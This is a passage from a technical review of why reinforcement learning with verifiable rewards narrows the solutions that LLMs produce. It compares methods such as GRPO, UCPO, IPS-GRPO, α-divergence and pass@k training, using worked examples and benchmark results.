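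This measure can also fall for reasons that do not involve other problems. In the five-answer example, if the incorrect half of the probability is spread over very many answers, plain gradient ascent has put nearly all the probability on answer 2 by the time it reaches 99 percent success. The log-probability of a correct answer drawn from the base model has then fallen by about 0.8 on average, although the success probability has nearly doubled and there is no second problem to interfere. A change of writing style would also lower the measure. Its correlation with pass@128 therefore does not isolate interference.

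The Qwen2.5-Math models provide more concrete evidence. They solve some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language. Before training, language was more accurate on the training problems, but code was more accurate on Minerva. Nguyen and colleagues found that during training the model gradually stopped using code on Minerva, and its performance there suffered. This resembles the earlier example of a model that drops method B because the training problems do not need it, except that here the reward favoured language, which was more accurate on those problems.

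Clipping does little to limit such side effects. The share of tokens outside the clipping range stayed stable for answers in the training batch but kept growing for answers outside the batch.

The proposed remedy, SELF, trains only on problems where the model's most probable answer is wrong and adds a forward KL penalty towards the base model. For the 7B Qwen model, pass@256 on Minerva was 66.9 percent before training, 60.7 percent after GRPO and 71.7 percent after SELF. Pass@1 was about 30 percent after either method. SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, so this comparison cannot show which change preserved coverage.

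### Less weight for easy prompts

*F-GRPO* also gives easy problems less weight. It multiplies every advantage in a group by the same factor, which shrinks as the share of correct rollouts grows. The paper calls the sampling effects it addresses "prompt-local", meaning they arise among the answers to a single problem. Two papers thus recommend nearly the same change, one to protect other problems and the other to protect rare answers to the same problem. An improvement in pass@k after down-weighting easy prompts is therefore consistent with both explanations.

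*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed reward of 1 among the correct rollouts in each group. If one of eight rollouts is correct, it gets an advantage of +0.88 and the others get −0.13. If seven are correct, each gets +0.02 and the incorrect one still gets −0.13, whereas GRPO would give each correct rollout +0.38 and the incorrect one −2.65. Groups that are all correct or all incorrect still produce no update.

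They prove that, without clipping, the expected update for groups of 8 is the gradient of

pass@1 + pass@2 / 2 + pass@3 / 3 + … + pass@7 / 7

Every term depends only on the success probability, so all fully correct policies still tie, but how much each problem counts changes. The slope of this sum is 5.2 at J = 0.1 and 1.1 at J = 0.9, whereas GRPO with large groups has a slope of 3.3 at both points.

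Premature convergence here means that accuracy stops improving at a level another algorithm could exceed. With Qwen3-8B, reward budgeting raised GRPO's average score on five benchmarks from 59.9 to 66.5 percent. Jia and colleagues describe these scores as averages over eight answers per problem, but every AIME score corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, which would rarely happen with such averages. For a 3B Llama model, they report that average pass@8 rose from 19.8 to 23.9 percent. These results support giving less weight to easy prompts as a way to raise accuracy, but they provide little evidence about the loss of rare solutions because the study did not measure coverage at large k.

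### Falling token entropy

Many studies describe the same plateau as entropy collapse. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, usually averaged over all positions in an answer. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, linked the fall in entropy during training to the plateau in accuracy. According to Jia and colleagues, Cui's team traced changes in entropy to the covariance between a token's log-probability and its update.

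A single choice shows why the covariance matters. Under the natural gradient, each option's probability p grows at the proportional rate A, its advantage, and the entropy H changes at the rate

dH/dt = −Cov( log p, A )

Entropy falls when the options the policy already prefers also tend to have higher advantages. Cui and colleagues proposed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that restrict updates on the tokens with the largest covariance.

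Jia and colleagues question whether low entropy causes the plateau. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and added an entropy bonus for the first 500 steps, to the loss in one run and to the reward in another. Both bonuses raised entropy, but after another 500 steps of ordinary GRPO, neither run had reached a higher plateau than the run without a bonus. A bonus that lasted throughout training might have worked better. In their comparison, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov scored below DAPO on Qwen3-8B, and reward budgeting improved accuracy while entropy mostly fell.

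Entropy can also stay high while the solutions converge, because most tokens don't affect the choice of method. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, of which one determines which of two equally likely methods is used and the other 199 determine only the wording. The method token has an entropy of 0.69. If the wording tokens average 0.30, the mean over all 200 is 0.302. If training then makes the model always choose the same method and raises the average entropy of the wording tokens to 0.31, the mean rises to 0.308 even though the model now uses only one method. This could explain why Wu and colleagues saw token entropy rise in some models whose final answers became more concentrated.

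### A strategy that other problems reinforce

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) combine the update rule and the effects between problems in one formula. They define two answers as belonging to the same strategy if reinforcing one makes the other more likely and both respond similarly to updates on other answers. On MATH500, dot products of the kind Nguyen and colleagues use were usually positive between answers that a person would say use the same method, but were weak or negative between answers that used different methods.

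In their analysis, a strategy's proportional growth is its average dot product with the answers to all training problems, where each answer is weighted by its advantage and by how often the policy gives it. If problems shared nothing and each answer had its own logit, differences in growth would reduce to the earlier drift, p₁a₁ − p₂a₂. With shared parameters, a general method such as brute-force calculation gains probability from successes on many problems, while a correct but specialised method may lose probability even on the problem where it works.

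They also state a theorem that GRPO and two related algorithms put nearly all the probability on one strategy. The proof assumes that no two strategies have exactly the same average advantage, and they argue that such ties have probability zero. But right-or-wrong rewards do produce ties. By their own formula for GRPO, every correct answer to a problem has the same expected advantage unless clipping intervenes, so two strategies that always succeed are tied. Without the assumption, the quantity that the proof shows is increasing can reach its maximum while the model still uses several strategies. The theorem is more plausible when strategies succeed at different rates, since there would be no tie and the more reliable strategy would take over.

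Huang, Xu and Li observed a collapse more severe than a loss of coverage. In runs with Qwen and Phi models, AIME 2026 accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly, even with a KL penalty. Ties among fully correct policies cannot explain the drop, because all those policies have the highest possible accuracy. The researchers say the model had too few strategies left to solve varied problems, but ordinary numerical instability could also cause a sudden drop.

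The paper's remedy suggests four strategies for each training problem and penalises unequal growth among them. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 56.7 percent on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3 percent for GRPO. Adding the suggested strategies to GRPO without the penalty left the score at 43.3 percent, so the gain depended on balancing the strategies. The paper supports the view that the update rule favours some methods, and adds that other problems help determine which ones. It gives less support to the idea that training on solved problems is the main fault.

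### Losses that begin before reinforcement learning

Coverage can fall even without reinforcement learning. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B for ten epochs on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early, then declined. The sampled solutions also used fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic operations.

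Reinforcement learning from several of these checkpoints did not solve the problem, and for larger k it could lower pass@k further. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), a workshop paper from the same group, also reports that pass@k does not recover. Comparing a base model with one that has had both kinds of training may therefore lead researchers to attribute an earlier loss to reinforcement learning. This does not explain the results of Yue and colleagues, whose main comparisons started reinforcement learning directly from base models.

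Supervised training doesn't always cause the loss either, since Wu and colleagues found that a supervised model kept its base model's coverage. The length of training and the data probably matter. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model on a broader set of reasoning problems, pass@k on AIME 2024 did not fall, though its improvement slowed.

Much of the lost variety could be recovered from saved checkpoints. Averaging the parameters of an early and a late checkpoint restored most of the lost pass@k and raised pass@1. GRPO then reached higher accuracy with less data starting from the averaged model than from the last checkpoint.

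They relate coverage to how unevenly success is spread over problems. If m is the mean of pass@1 over the problems and v is its variance, then for k of at least 2

average pass@k ≤ 1 − ( (1 − m)² + v )^(k/2)

At a fixed mean, a larger variance lowers the right-hand side. With longer fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model became almost always right on some problems and almost always wrong on others. The mean rose, but so did the variance, and Dang and colleagues give the increase in variance as the direct reason pass@k fell.

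The inequality gives an upper limit on pass@k, and this limit becomes loose as k grows. In the background section's two-problem example, the trained model solves one problem on 90 percent of tries and never solves the other. At k = 2, the formula gives the model's exact pass@2 of 49.5 percent. At k = 64, it gives a limit of almost 100 percent, but the actual value is 50 percent. Coverage at large k depends on how many problems have a success probability close to zero, and the variance alone does not determine that number.

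### What remains if each problem has only one correct answer

In a small experiment, Dang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to assign points to one of two classes. Each input had exactly one correct label, so a tie among correct policies could not affect the result. As training continued, pass@1 improved but pass@k fell, and the classifier became very confident on almost every test input, including those it got wrong.

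For example, suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 on three quarters of the inputs and 0.3 on the rest. Its pass@1 is 60 percent and its pass@8 is 98.6 percent. If training moves these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, pass@1 rises to 74.5 percent and pass@8 drops to 76.9 percent.

Maximising the reward can also reduce coverage when a model cannot tell two kinds of problem apart. Suppose the answer is "yes" for 60 percent of the problems and "no" for the rest, and the model says "yes" on 60 percent of tries whatever the problem. Its pass@1 is 52 percent and its pass@8 is 99 percent. Among policies that treat every problem alike, the reward determines a single best one, which always says "yes". That policy scores 60 percent at every k, so it has a higher pass@1 but lower coverage. A model that learned to distinguish the two kinds of problem could improve both pass@1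 and pass@8.

The main findings therefore depend on the tie to different degrees.

| Finding | Requires several correct answers to a problem | Requires them to be equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@k falls at large k while pass@1 rises | No | No |
| Accuracy itself collapses late in training | No | No |
| The model stops writing code on Minerva | Yes | No |
| Correct answers to one problem become less varied | Yes | No, but a tie makes the loss free of cost |
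| The policy settles on one of several answers that are always correct | Yes | Yes |

Dang and colleagues also state that, with several equally good options and one bad one, REINFORCE and GRPO end up choosing a single good option with probability 1, even when the options start out equally likely. For GRPO, the proof assumes that updates keep a minimum average size while several good options remain. But groups with only correct rollouts give no update, and they become the norm as errors disappear, so the GRPO result needs a different proof.

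To separate the two causes, researchers could train on problems with exactly one correct response. Ordinary mathematics problems do not qualify, even if only one final number is right, because the model can reach that number through many different texts. Countdown puzzles would work if the model wrote only the finished expression and the verifier accepted only one way of ordering it. Researchers could then use a solver to select one set of puzzles with exactly one solution and another with many, matched for the base model's success rate.

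The main comparison would be between a model trained on single-solution puzzles and one trained on puzzles with many solutions, with the same number of rollouts and updates. Both would be tested on the same held-out puzzles, each with one solution. Together, the single-solution training puzzles should require every common opening, so that dropping any of them always lowers reward. If coverage fell equally after both kinds of training, effects between problems would be enough to explain the loss. If it fell only after training on puzzles with many solutions, the freedom to choose among correct answers would be necessary for the loss.

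A second test would instead remove the effects of training on other problems, by training a separate copy of the model on each many-solution puzzle and measuring PCMD, the chance that two correct answers differ, on that same puzzle. Any fall in PCMD could then come only from training on that puzzle. Stopping some copies at the first success and training others for much longer would also show how much of the fall comes from overtraining.

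## Proposals that state which correct answers to keep

The reward is the same however a model divides probability among correct answers, so several groups have designed training methods that specify a division. Some methods keep the base model's proportions, which makes the filtered model the target, and others aim to give every correct answer the same probability. A third approach trains on pass@k, which raises coverage without specifying a division. The results are also evidence about what causes the collapse, since each method changes one of the proposed causes.

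### Training towards the filtered model

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, take the filtered model as a fixed target for each prompt. Dymetman is a co-author. They minimise an α-divergence, one of a family of measures that runs from the forward KL (α = 0) to the reverse KL (α = 1). The trainer samples rollouts from the current policy, as in GRPO, but replaces the verifier's mark with

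(p(y) / π(y))^(1−α) − 1

where p is the filtered model and π the current policy. Incorrect answers always get −1, because p gives them no probability. A correct answer gets more the further its probability lies below the target. A cap of 10 limits the noise from very large ratios.

The table shows this reward for the narrow policy in the five-answer example, (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), which mostly gives answer 3. The target is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0).

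| α | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answers 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 7.80 | −0.59 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 1.83 | 4.11 | −0.49 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.09 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.001 | −1 |

With α = 0.999, the reward is almost exactly the verifier's mark minus 1, so training reduces to REINFORCE. With small α, rare correct answers get a much higher reward than the common one. This would be true even in a group where every rollout is correct, for which GRPO would make no update.

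A theorem in the same paper explains what α controls. For a policy with success probability J, the divergence from the filtered model is

(1 − J^α) / (α(1 − α)) + J^α × D

where D is the α-divergence between the policy's shares among correct answers and the base model's. The first term measures failure and the second measures lost proportions. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit and the second does not. Take the narrow policy above, which succeeds 98 percent of the time, and a policy that succeeds 93 percent of the time but keeps the base model's proportions. The second policy is closer to the target at any α below about 0.92, and the narrow one is closer above that.

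The target stays fixed throughout training, whereas the condition-and-refit process of Shenfeld and colleagues takes a new target from each new policy. With one logit per answer, the first update from the base model still favours the likelier correct answers. Later updates undo this because the target keeps the original proportions.

Calculating p(y) requires the base model's success probability on the problem. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate it by averaging the ratio of base-model to policy probability over the problem's own four rollouts, counting incorrect rollouts as zero. With this estimate, the four values of p/π always average 1, so a lone correct rollout gets a ratio of 4 whether its answer is rare or common. The method can therefore favour a rare answer only when another correct answer appears in the same group. Estimating the success probability from 128 base-model samples removes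 this restriction, but it brought no clear improvement.

### Results on formal proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on theorems in the proof checker Lean, so lucky guesses cannot explain the results. They started from a 7B prover, trained it on about 10,000 problems, and drew 256 proofs for each of 200 held-out problems. The GRPO runs used the Dr. GRPO variant, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The last column gives the chance that two lemmas drawn at random from one problem's proofs, including failed ones, are different.

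| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Variety of lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3 | 86.5 | 0.88 |
| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 | 0.67 |
| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 0.87 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely correct proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 0.79 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 | 0.89 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 0.86 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 0.83 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 0.79 |
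| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 0.66 |

The GRPO-trained model solved 11 fewer problems than the base model, so coverage can fall even when every accepted answer is sound. On one problem, it wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. The run with α = 0.999 lost nearly as much coverage as GRPO, as the theory predicts, while the run with α = 0.25 lost none.

The evidence that small α raises coverage above the base model's is weaker. The difference between 88.5 and 86.5 percent is four problems, and an ordinary KL penalty came within three problems of the best result. Pass@256 also varied between neighbouring settings, from 84.5 percent at α = 0.95 to 86.0 at 0.96 and 81.5 at 0.97. Chance may therefore partly explain the result at 0.96, where the model was almost as accurate as GRPO's and solved ten more problems.

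None of these models came close to the accuracy of the filtered model, which would succeed on every try. With α = 0.25, accuracy rose by less than seven points. Training lasted only about three passes through the data, but the forward KL can also cause a lasting loss of accuracy when the model cannot represent its target, as happened in Dymetman's three-digit task. Dymetman says that theory does not yet explain which divergence gives which guarantee in such cases.

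The results also do not identify the cause of GRPO's collapse. A small α changes which policy is best for a limited model, as the misspecification account requires, but it also changes the updates during training. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest starting with a small α and raising it during training, but they have not run this test. If the final model kept more variety than one trained with a large α from the start, the training path would matter. If both models ended up equally narrow, the optimum for the limited model would be the more likely cause.

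A policy that matched the filtered model perfectly would still have the base model's biases. Rare methods would stay rare, and flawed derivations that reach the right result would stay as common relative to sound ones.

### Penalties that use another divergence

*The Choice of Divergence* keeps the reward and changes the penalty for diverging from the base model. Its method, DPH-RL, uses either the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. The forward KL averages over the base model's answers, so it still penalizes the policy for answers it has stopped producing. The paper calls this rehearsal. DPH-RL beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k in tests on mathematics and database queries, using Llama and Qwen models of 7B to 32B parameters.

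If the policy can represent any distribution, both the forward and reverse KL penalties keep the base model's proportions among correct answers. So does the Jensen–Shannon penalty, and any other penalty of the form β Σ a(y) f(π(y)/a(y)), where a is the base model and f is a convex function. Under these penalties, the ratio π(y)/a(y) at the optimum depends only on the reward, which is the same for every correct answer. If DPH-RL preserves more solutions than a reverse KL penalty, the reason must be the training path, limits on what the model can represent, or the way the code estimates the penalty.

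### Equal probability for every correct answer

Lochab and colleagues aim at the uniform-correct policy with an objective that they call Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO). If q is the policy's shares among correct answers and u is the uniform distribution over the same answers, they maximise

log J − τ KL(u, q)

Neither term can exceed zero, and only the uniform-correct policy makes both zero, so it is the only optimum for any positive τ. Minimising the forward KL to the filtered model similarly means maximising log J − KL(filtered, q), so the two proposals differ mainly in the distribution that q should match.

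The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters for rare answers. Minimising KL(q, u) would also favour equal shares, but its gradient for an answer shrinks with that answer's share. Suppose three correct answers have shares of 0.1, 49.95 and 49.95 percent. With one logit per answer, minimising KL(u, q) pushes up the first logit about 50 times as strongly as minimising KL(q, u) does.

With this policy, the objective's exact gradient gives

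d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = (1 − τ − J)(q₁ − q₂)

Without the uniformity term, the first factor would be 1 − J and the more likely answer would always gain. With τ = 0.2, the value Lochab and colleagues use, the more likely answer gains until success reaches 80 percent, and above that the rarer answer catches up.

Their training code uses a different update, however. It takes GRPO's advantage for correct rollouts, A⁺, and redistributes it. If n rollouts in a group are correct, rollout i gets n × A⁺ × wᵢ, where

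wᵢ = (1 − τ)/n + τ × (1/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πⱼ)

and the sum runs over the correct rollouts. In the five-answer example, suppose a group of 8 contains answer 2 twice, answer 1 once and five incorrect answers. GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of 1.29. UCPO gives 1.22 to each copy of answer 2 and 1.44 to answer 1.

This redistribution weakens the correction. In large groups it multiplies GRPO's drift towards the likelier answer by 1 − τ, so τ = 0.2 slows the drift by a fifth but never reverses it. If all rollouts are correct, A⁺ is zero, so there is nothing to redistribute. Every fully correct policy is therefore a stationary point of the actual update, as in GRPO, although the written objective has only one optimum. UCPO nevertheless kept the three correct outputs nearly balanced in the 20-output experiment described earlier, and more so at larger τ. This calculation predicts less balance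 than that unless τ was close to 1.

In a language model, UCPO's weights also depend on the probabilities of complete texts, which differ enormously. Suppose two correct answers have 500 and 700 tokens, and every token has a probability of 0.8. The shorter answer is more than 10¹⁹ times as probable as the longer one, so the longer one gets almost all of the weight that depends on rarity. If four of eight rollouts are correct, the least probable text gets 1.6 times GRPO's advantage and the other three get 0.8 times each. UCPO then works much like the bonus for unlikely proofs in the Lean experiment, and it may favour long answers over unusual methods.

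### What UCPO achieved

Lochab and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems without a KL penalty. The scores are percentages averaged over five benchmarks, written as pass@1/pass@64. "Entropy advantage" adds a bonus based on token entropy to each advantage.

| Model | GRPO | UCPO | Entropy advantage | Pass@k training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 39.7 / 78.3 | 40.1 / 75.5 | 35.1 / 77.9 |
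| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 42.7 / 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 33.9 / 73.2 | 32.1 / 72.4 | 28.8 / 71.1 |

UCPO raised average pass@64 over GRPO by 3.5, 3.6 and 4.8 points on the three models. Pass@1 fell by 2.0 points for the smallest model and changed by at most 0.2 for the other two. The pass@64 gains look less secure because, for two of the models, a few problems account for most of the improvement. Two of the five benchmarks are AIME sets with 30 problems each, so the distilled 7B model's largest gain, 10 points on AIME 2024, is three problems. Those three and one more on AIME 2025 account for about three quarters of that model's average gain. For Qwen2.5, six AIME problems account for more than four fifths.

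A larger τ did not always help. On the 1.5B model, average pass@64 over four benchmarks was highest at τ = 0.2, and at τ = 0.5 it fell a point below GRPO's. Lochab and colleagues attribute the drop to large, noisy weights on improbable answers, which using whole-text probabilities would produce.

They also measured variety directly, as the share of formulas in a correct answer that appear in no other correct answer to the same problem. The average rose from 0.182 with GRPO to 0.215 with UCPO, and on AIME it rose from 0.150 to 0.218. But a problem with only one correct answer scores 1, because there is no other correct answer in which its formulas could appear. If a model solves 20 problems with an average score of 0.15, and a new training method adds two problems that it solves exactly once, the average rises to 0.23 even though the answers to the first 20 are no more varied. Unless the calculation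 left out such problems, they could account for much of the gain on AIME. The gain on MATH, from 0.173 to 0.196, is smaller but more convincing, because the models solve nearly every problem there.

The entropy advantage raised pass@64 almost as much as UCPO did on the two 7B models, but its average formula score was 0.181, the same as GRPO's. A method can therefore raise coverage without making correct answers more varied.

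### Why an entropy bonus needs a very small weight

As noted earlier, the optimum under an entropy bonus with weight τ gives each incorrect answer e^(−1/τ) times the probability of a correct one, not zero as Lochab and colleagues state. With N incorrect answers for every correct one, the optimal success probability is therefore

J = 1 / (1 + N e^(−1/τ))

With N = 10⁶ incorrect answers per correct one and τ = 0.1, J is about 2 percent. Reaching 99 percent requires τ ≈ 0.054. In general, J exceeds one half only if τ is below 1/ln N. For texts of realistic length, N could easily be 10¹⁰⁰, so τ would have to be below about 0.004.

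A weight that small has little effect while the reward gradient is strong. But when every rollout in a group is correct, the reward gradient is zero and only the bonus still acts on that problem, pushing probability towards correct and incorrect answers alike. Lochab and colleagues tried four weights between 0.0005 and 0.005 on the 1.5B model. The best raised average pass@64 by 0.2 points over GRPO, and the worst lowered it by 1.5. The uniform-correct policy therefore poorly describes what an entropy bonus achieves in practice.

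### Dividing the reward by an outcome's frequency

Sinha and colleagues want an outcome's probability to be proportional to its reward. With a right-or-wrong reward, this again means equal probability for all correct outcomes and none for incorrect ones. Their method, inverse probability scaling (IPS), divides each reward by the probability of its outcome. For a policy with one logit per outcome, the logit then changes at the rate

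r_i − p_i Σ r

At the start of the five-answer example, the logits of answers 1, 2 and 3 rise at rates of 0.70, 0.34 and 0.46. The rarest correct answer therefore rises fastest, whereas it rises slowest under plain gradient ascent. The force towards equal shares doesn't fade as J approaches 1. Sinha and colleagues prove that this idealised training converges to the target.

IPS-GRPO estimates each outcome's probability by its frequency in the group, then computes GRPO advantages from the scaled rewards. Suppose eight rollouts are all correct, six with outcome A and two with outcome B. The scaled reward is 1.33 for each A and 4 for each B, which gives advantages of −0.58 and +1.73. Ordinary GRPO would make no update here. IPS-GRPO makes A less likely even though it is correct, because A's scaled reward is below the group mean. That mean equals the number of different correct outcomes in the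 group, which is two here, so any outcome that makes up more than half of this group falls below it.

IPS-GRPO has no effect on a problem with one correct final answer if "outcome" means the final answer. Suppose five of eight rollouts reach the correct number. Each correct rollout then has a scaled reward of 1.6 instead of 1, but the mean and standard deviation grow by the same factor, so standardising leaves exactly the GRPO advantages. Treating each complete text as a separate outcome doesn't help either. If all the texts differ, every correct rollout has a frequency of one in eight, and the factor cancels again. IPS-GRPO therefore needs a definition of "outcome" that is finer than the final answer but coarser than the complete text.

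The puzzles with several valid hypotheses described earlier come from the HypoSpace benchmark, which defines when two answers count as the same. A program converts each answer into a standard form and treats equivalent graphs, block structures or Boolean expressions as one hypothesis. Estimating frequency is still delicate. On the causal-graph task, recovery was 18 percent with groups of 4 and between 26 and 44 percent with groups of 16 or more, with no steady trend. The headline figure of 44 percent was the best result from the 15 tested combinations of group size and minimum frequency.

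Sinha and colleagues also applied the method to designing drug molecules, where each molecule is a natural unit and rewards range from 0 to 1. With 10,000 evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 different molecules with rewards above 0.85, compared with 418 for REINVENT, an established method. With graded rewards, though, making probability proportional to reward can leave most of the probability on poor outcomes. If 10 outcomes have a reward of 0.9 and 1,000 have a reward of 0.1, the 10 good outcomes together get only about 8 percent of the probability. Binary rewards avoid this because incorrect outcomes get zero reward.

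FlowRL, the distribution-matching method that Zhu, Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2025, collapsed in the symmetric grid world. On the three HypoSpace tasks, it recovered 13, 27 and 11 percent of the valid hypotheses, worse than GRPO on the first two and slightly better on the third. The developers of a competing method reported these numbers. The results suggest that training can still lose diversity under an objective with a varied optimum if the updates do not lead to that optimum. The published UCPO update may have the same problem.

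### Training on pass@k

Pass@k training, proposed by Zhipeng Chen and colleagues in 2025, rewards a set of k rollouts if at least one of them is correct. A correct rollout therefore changes the set's reward only when the other k − 1 are all wrong. Suppose k = 4 and two of eight rollouts are correct. If one correct rollout is grouped with three of the other seven at random, the chance that all three are wrong is 20/35, or 57 percent. If six of the eight are correct, the chance is zero, because only two are wrong.

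This objective leaves fully correct policies tied, for the reason given earlier. Like *F-GRPO*, it only moves weight from easy problems to hard ones.

This explains both the benefit and the drawback. In Lochab and colleagues' experiments, pass@k training raised average pass@64 over GRPO by 3.1, 0.2 and 2.8 points but lowered pass@1 by 4.7 to 6.7 points. In Lean, it left accuracy within a point of the base model's and preserved the variety of lemmas. A model that receives almost no updates on problems it already solves has little opportunity to lose any of its solutions to them. The Lean run also received less training than the others, with 16 problems per step instead of 128 and half the learning rate.

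Pass@k training can prevent a loss of coverage without specifying how to divide probability among correct answers. This supports the view that the selection of problems contributes to the loss. However, pass@k training does not help a user who wants several different solutions to a problem that the model already solves reliably.

### What counts as a different answer

The proposals work with different units, and the choice of unit can change the target.

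| Method | Target among correct answers | Unit in practice | Problem with one right number |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-divergence training | Base model's proportions | Complete text | Protects the proportions of the texts |
| UCPO | Equal shares | Complete text | Favours the least probable texts |
| IPS-GRPO | Shares proportional to reward | Final outcome | Same as GRPO |
| Pass@k training | None | None | Gives the problem more weight if it is hard |

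The filtered model has the advantage that it does not depend on the unit being counted. Suppose 90 percent of the base model's correct answers use method A, spread evenly over 1,000 texts, and 10 percent use method B, always in the same text. Removing incorrect answers leaves these shares unchanged whether one counts texts or methods. The uniform-correct policy gives B a share of 50 percent if the unit is the method but 0.1 percent if the unit is the text, so training for equal shares of texts would nearly eliminate the rarer method.

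To avoid this problem, UCPO would need labels that identify the strategy of each answer. These are easy to obtain for colourings, graphs and molecules, where a program can recognise equivalent solutions. In ordinary mathematics, labelling requires judging which differences matter. Induction is clearly a different method from direct proof, but replacing one algebraic identity with another may not change the method.

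Spreading probability over outcomes also does not spread it over the paths to each outcome. In the two-outcome grid world of Sinha and colleagues, IPS-GRPO kept the two outcomes about equally frequent, but the policy used only a few of the paths to each. Every proof of a theorem ends at the same theorem, so a trainer who wants varied proofs would have to define the proof method as the outcome.

### The cost in accuracy and the comparison with the base model

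Accuracy and variety do not conflict in principle, since the filtered model and the uniform-correct policy both succeed on every try. In finished runs, the loss in accuracy was close to zero for UCPO on the 7B models, about eight points for α = 0.25 in Lean, and five to seven points for pass@k training on mathematics.

When a method has higher coverage but lower accuracy than GRPO, its coverage may be higher only because the model has moved less from its starting point. Yuan and colleagues obtained a similar tradeoff by stopping ordinary training early. When accuracy is equal, as with UCPO on the 7B models, less training cannot fully explain the higher coverage.

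A comparison with the base model shows whether a method prevents the loss of coverage or only reduces it. The Lean study includes this comparison for every method. Lochab and colleagues show that Qwen2.5 after GRPO falls below its base model at large k, but they don't give the base model's scores next to UCPO's, so UCPO may have recovered all of the lost coverage or only part of it. The main comparison by Sinha and colleagues also omits the base model.

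The simplest way to keep both accuracy and coverage is to draw half of the answers from the base model and half from the GRPO model, but none of the three studies tests this. In Lean, this mixture would have a pass@1 of 62.7 percent, slightly higher than the 62.0 percent for α = 0.25. Its pass@256 would be at least roughly equal to the base model's pass@128, because about half of its tries would come from the base model. The mixture would require keeping two models, but a method that trains a single model for variety should at least match it.
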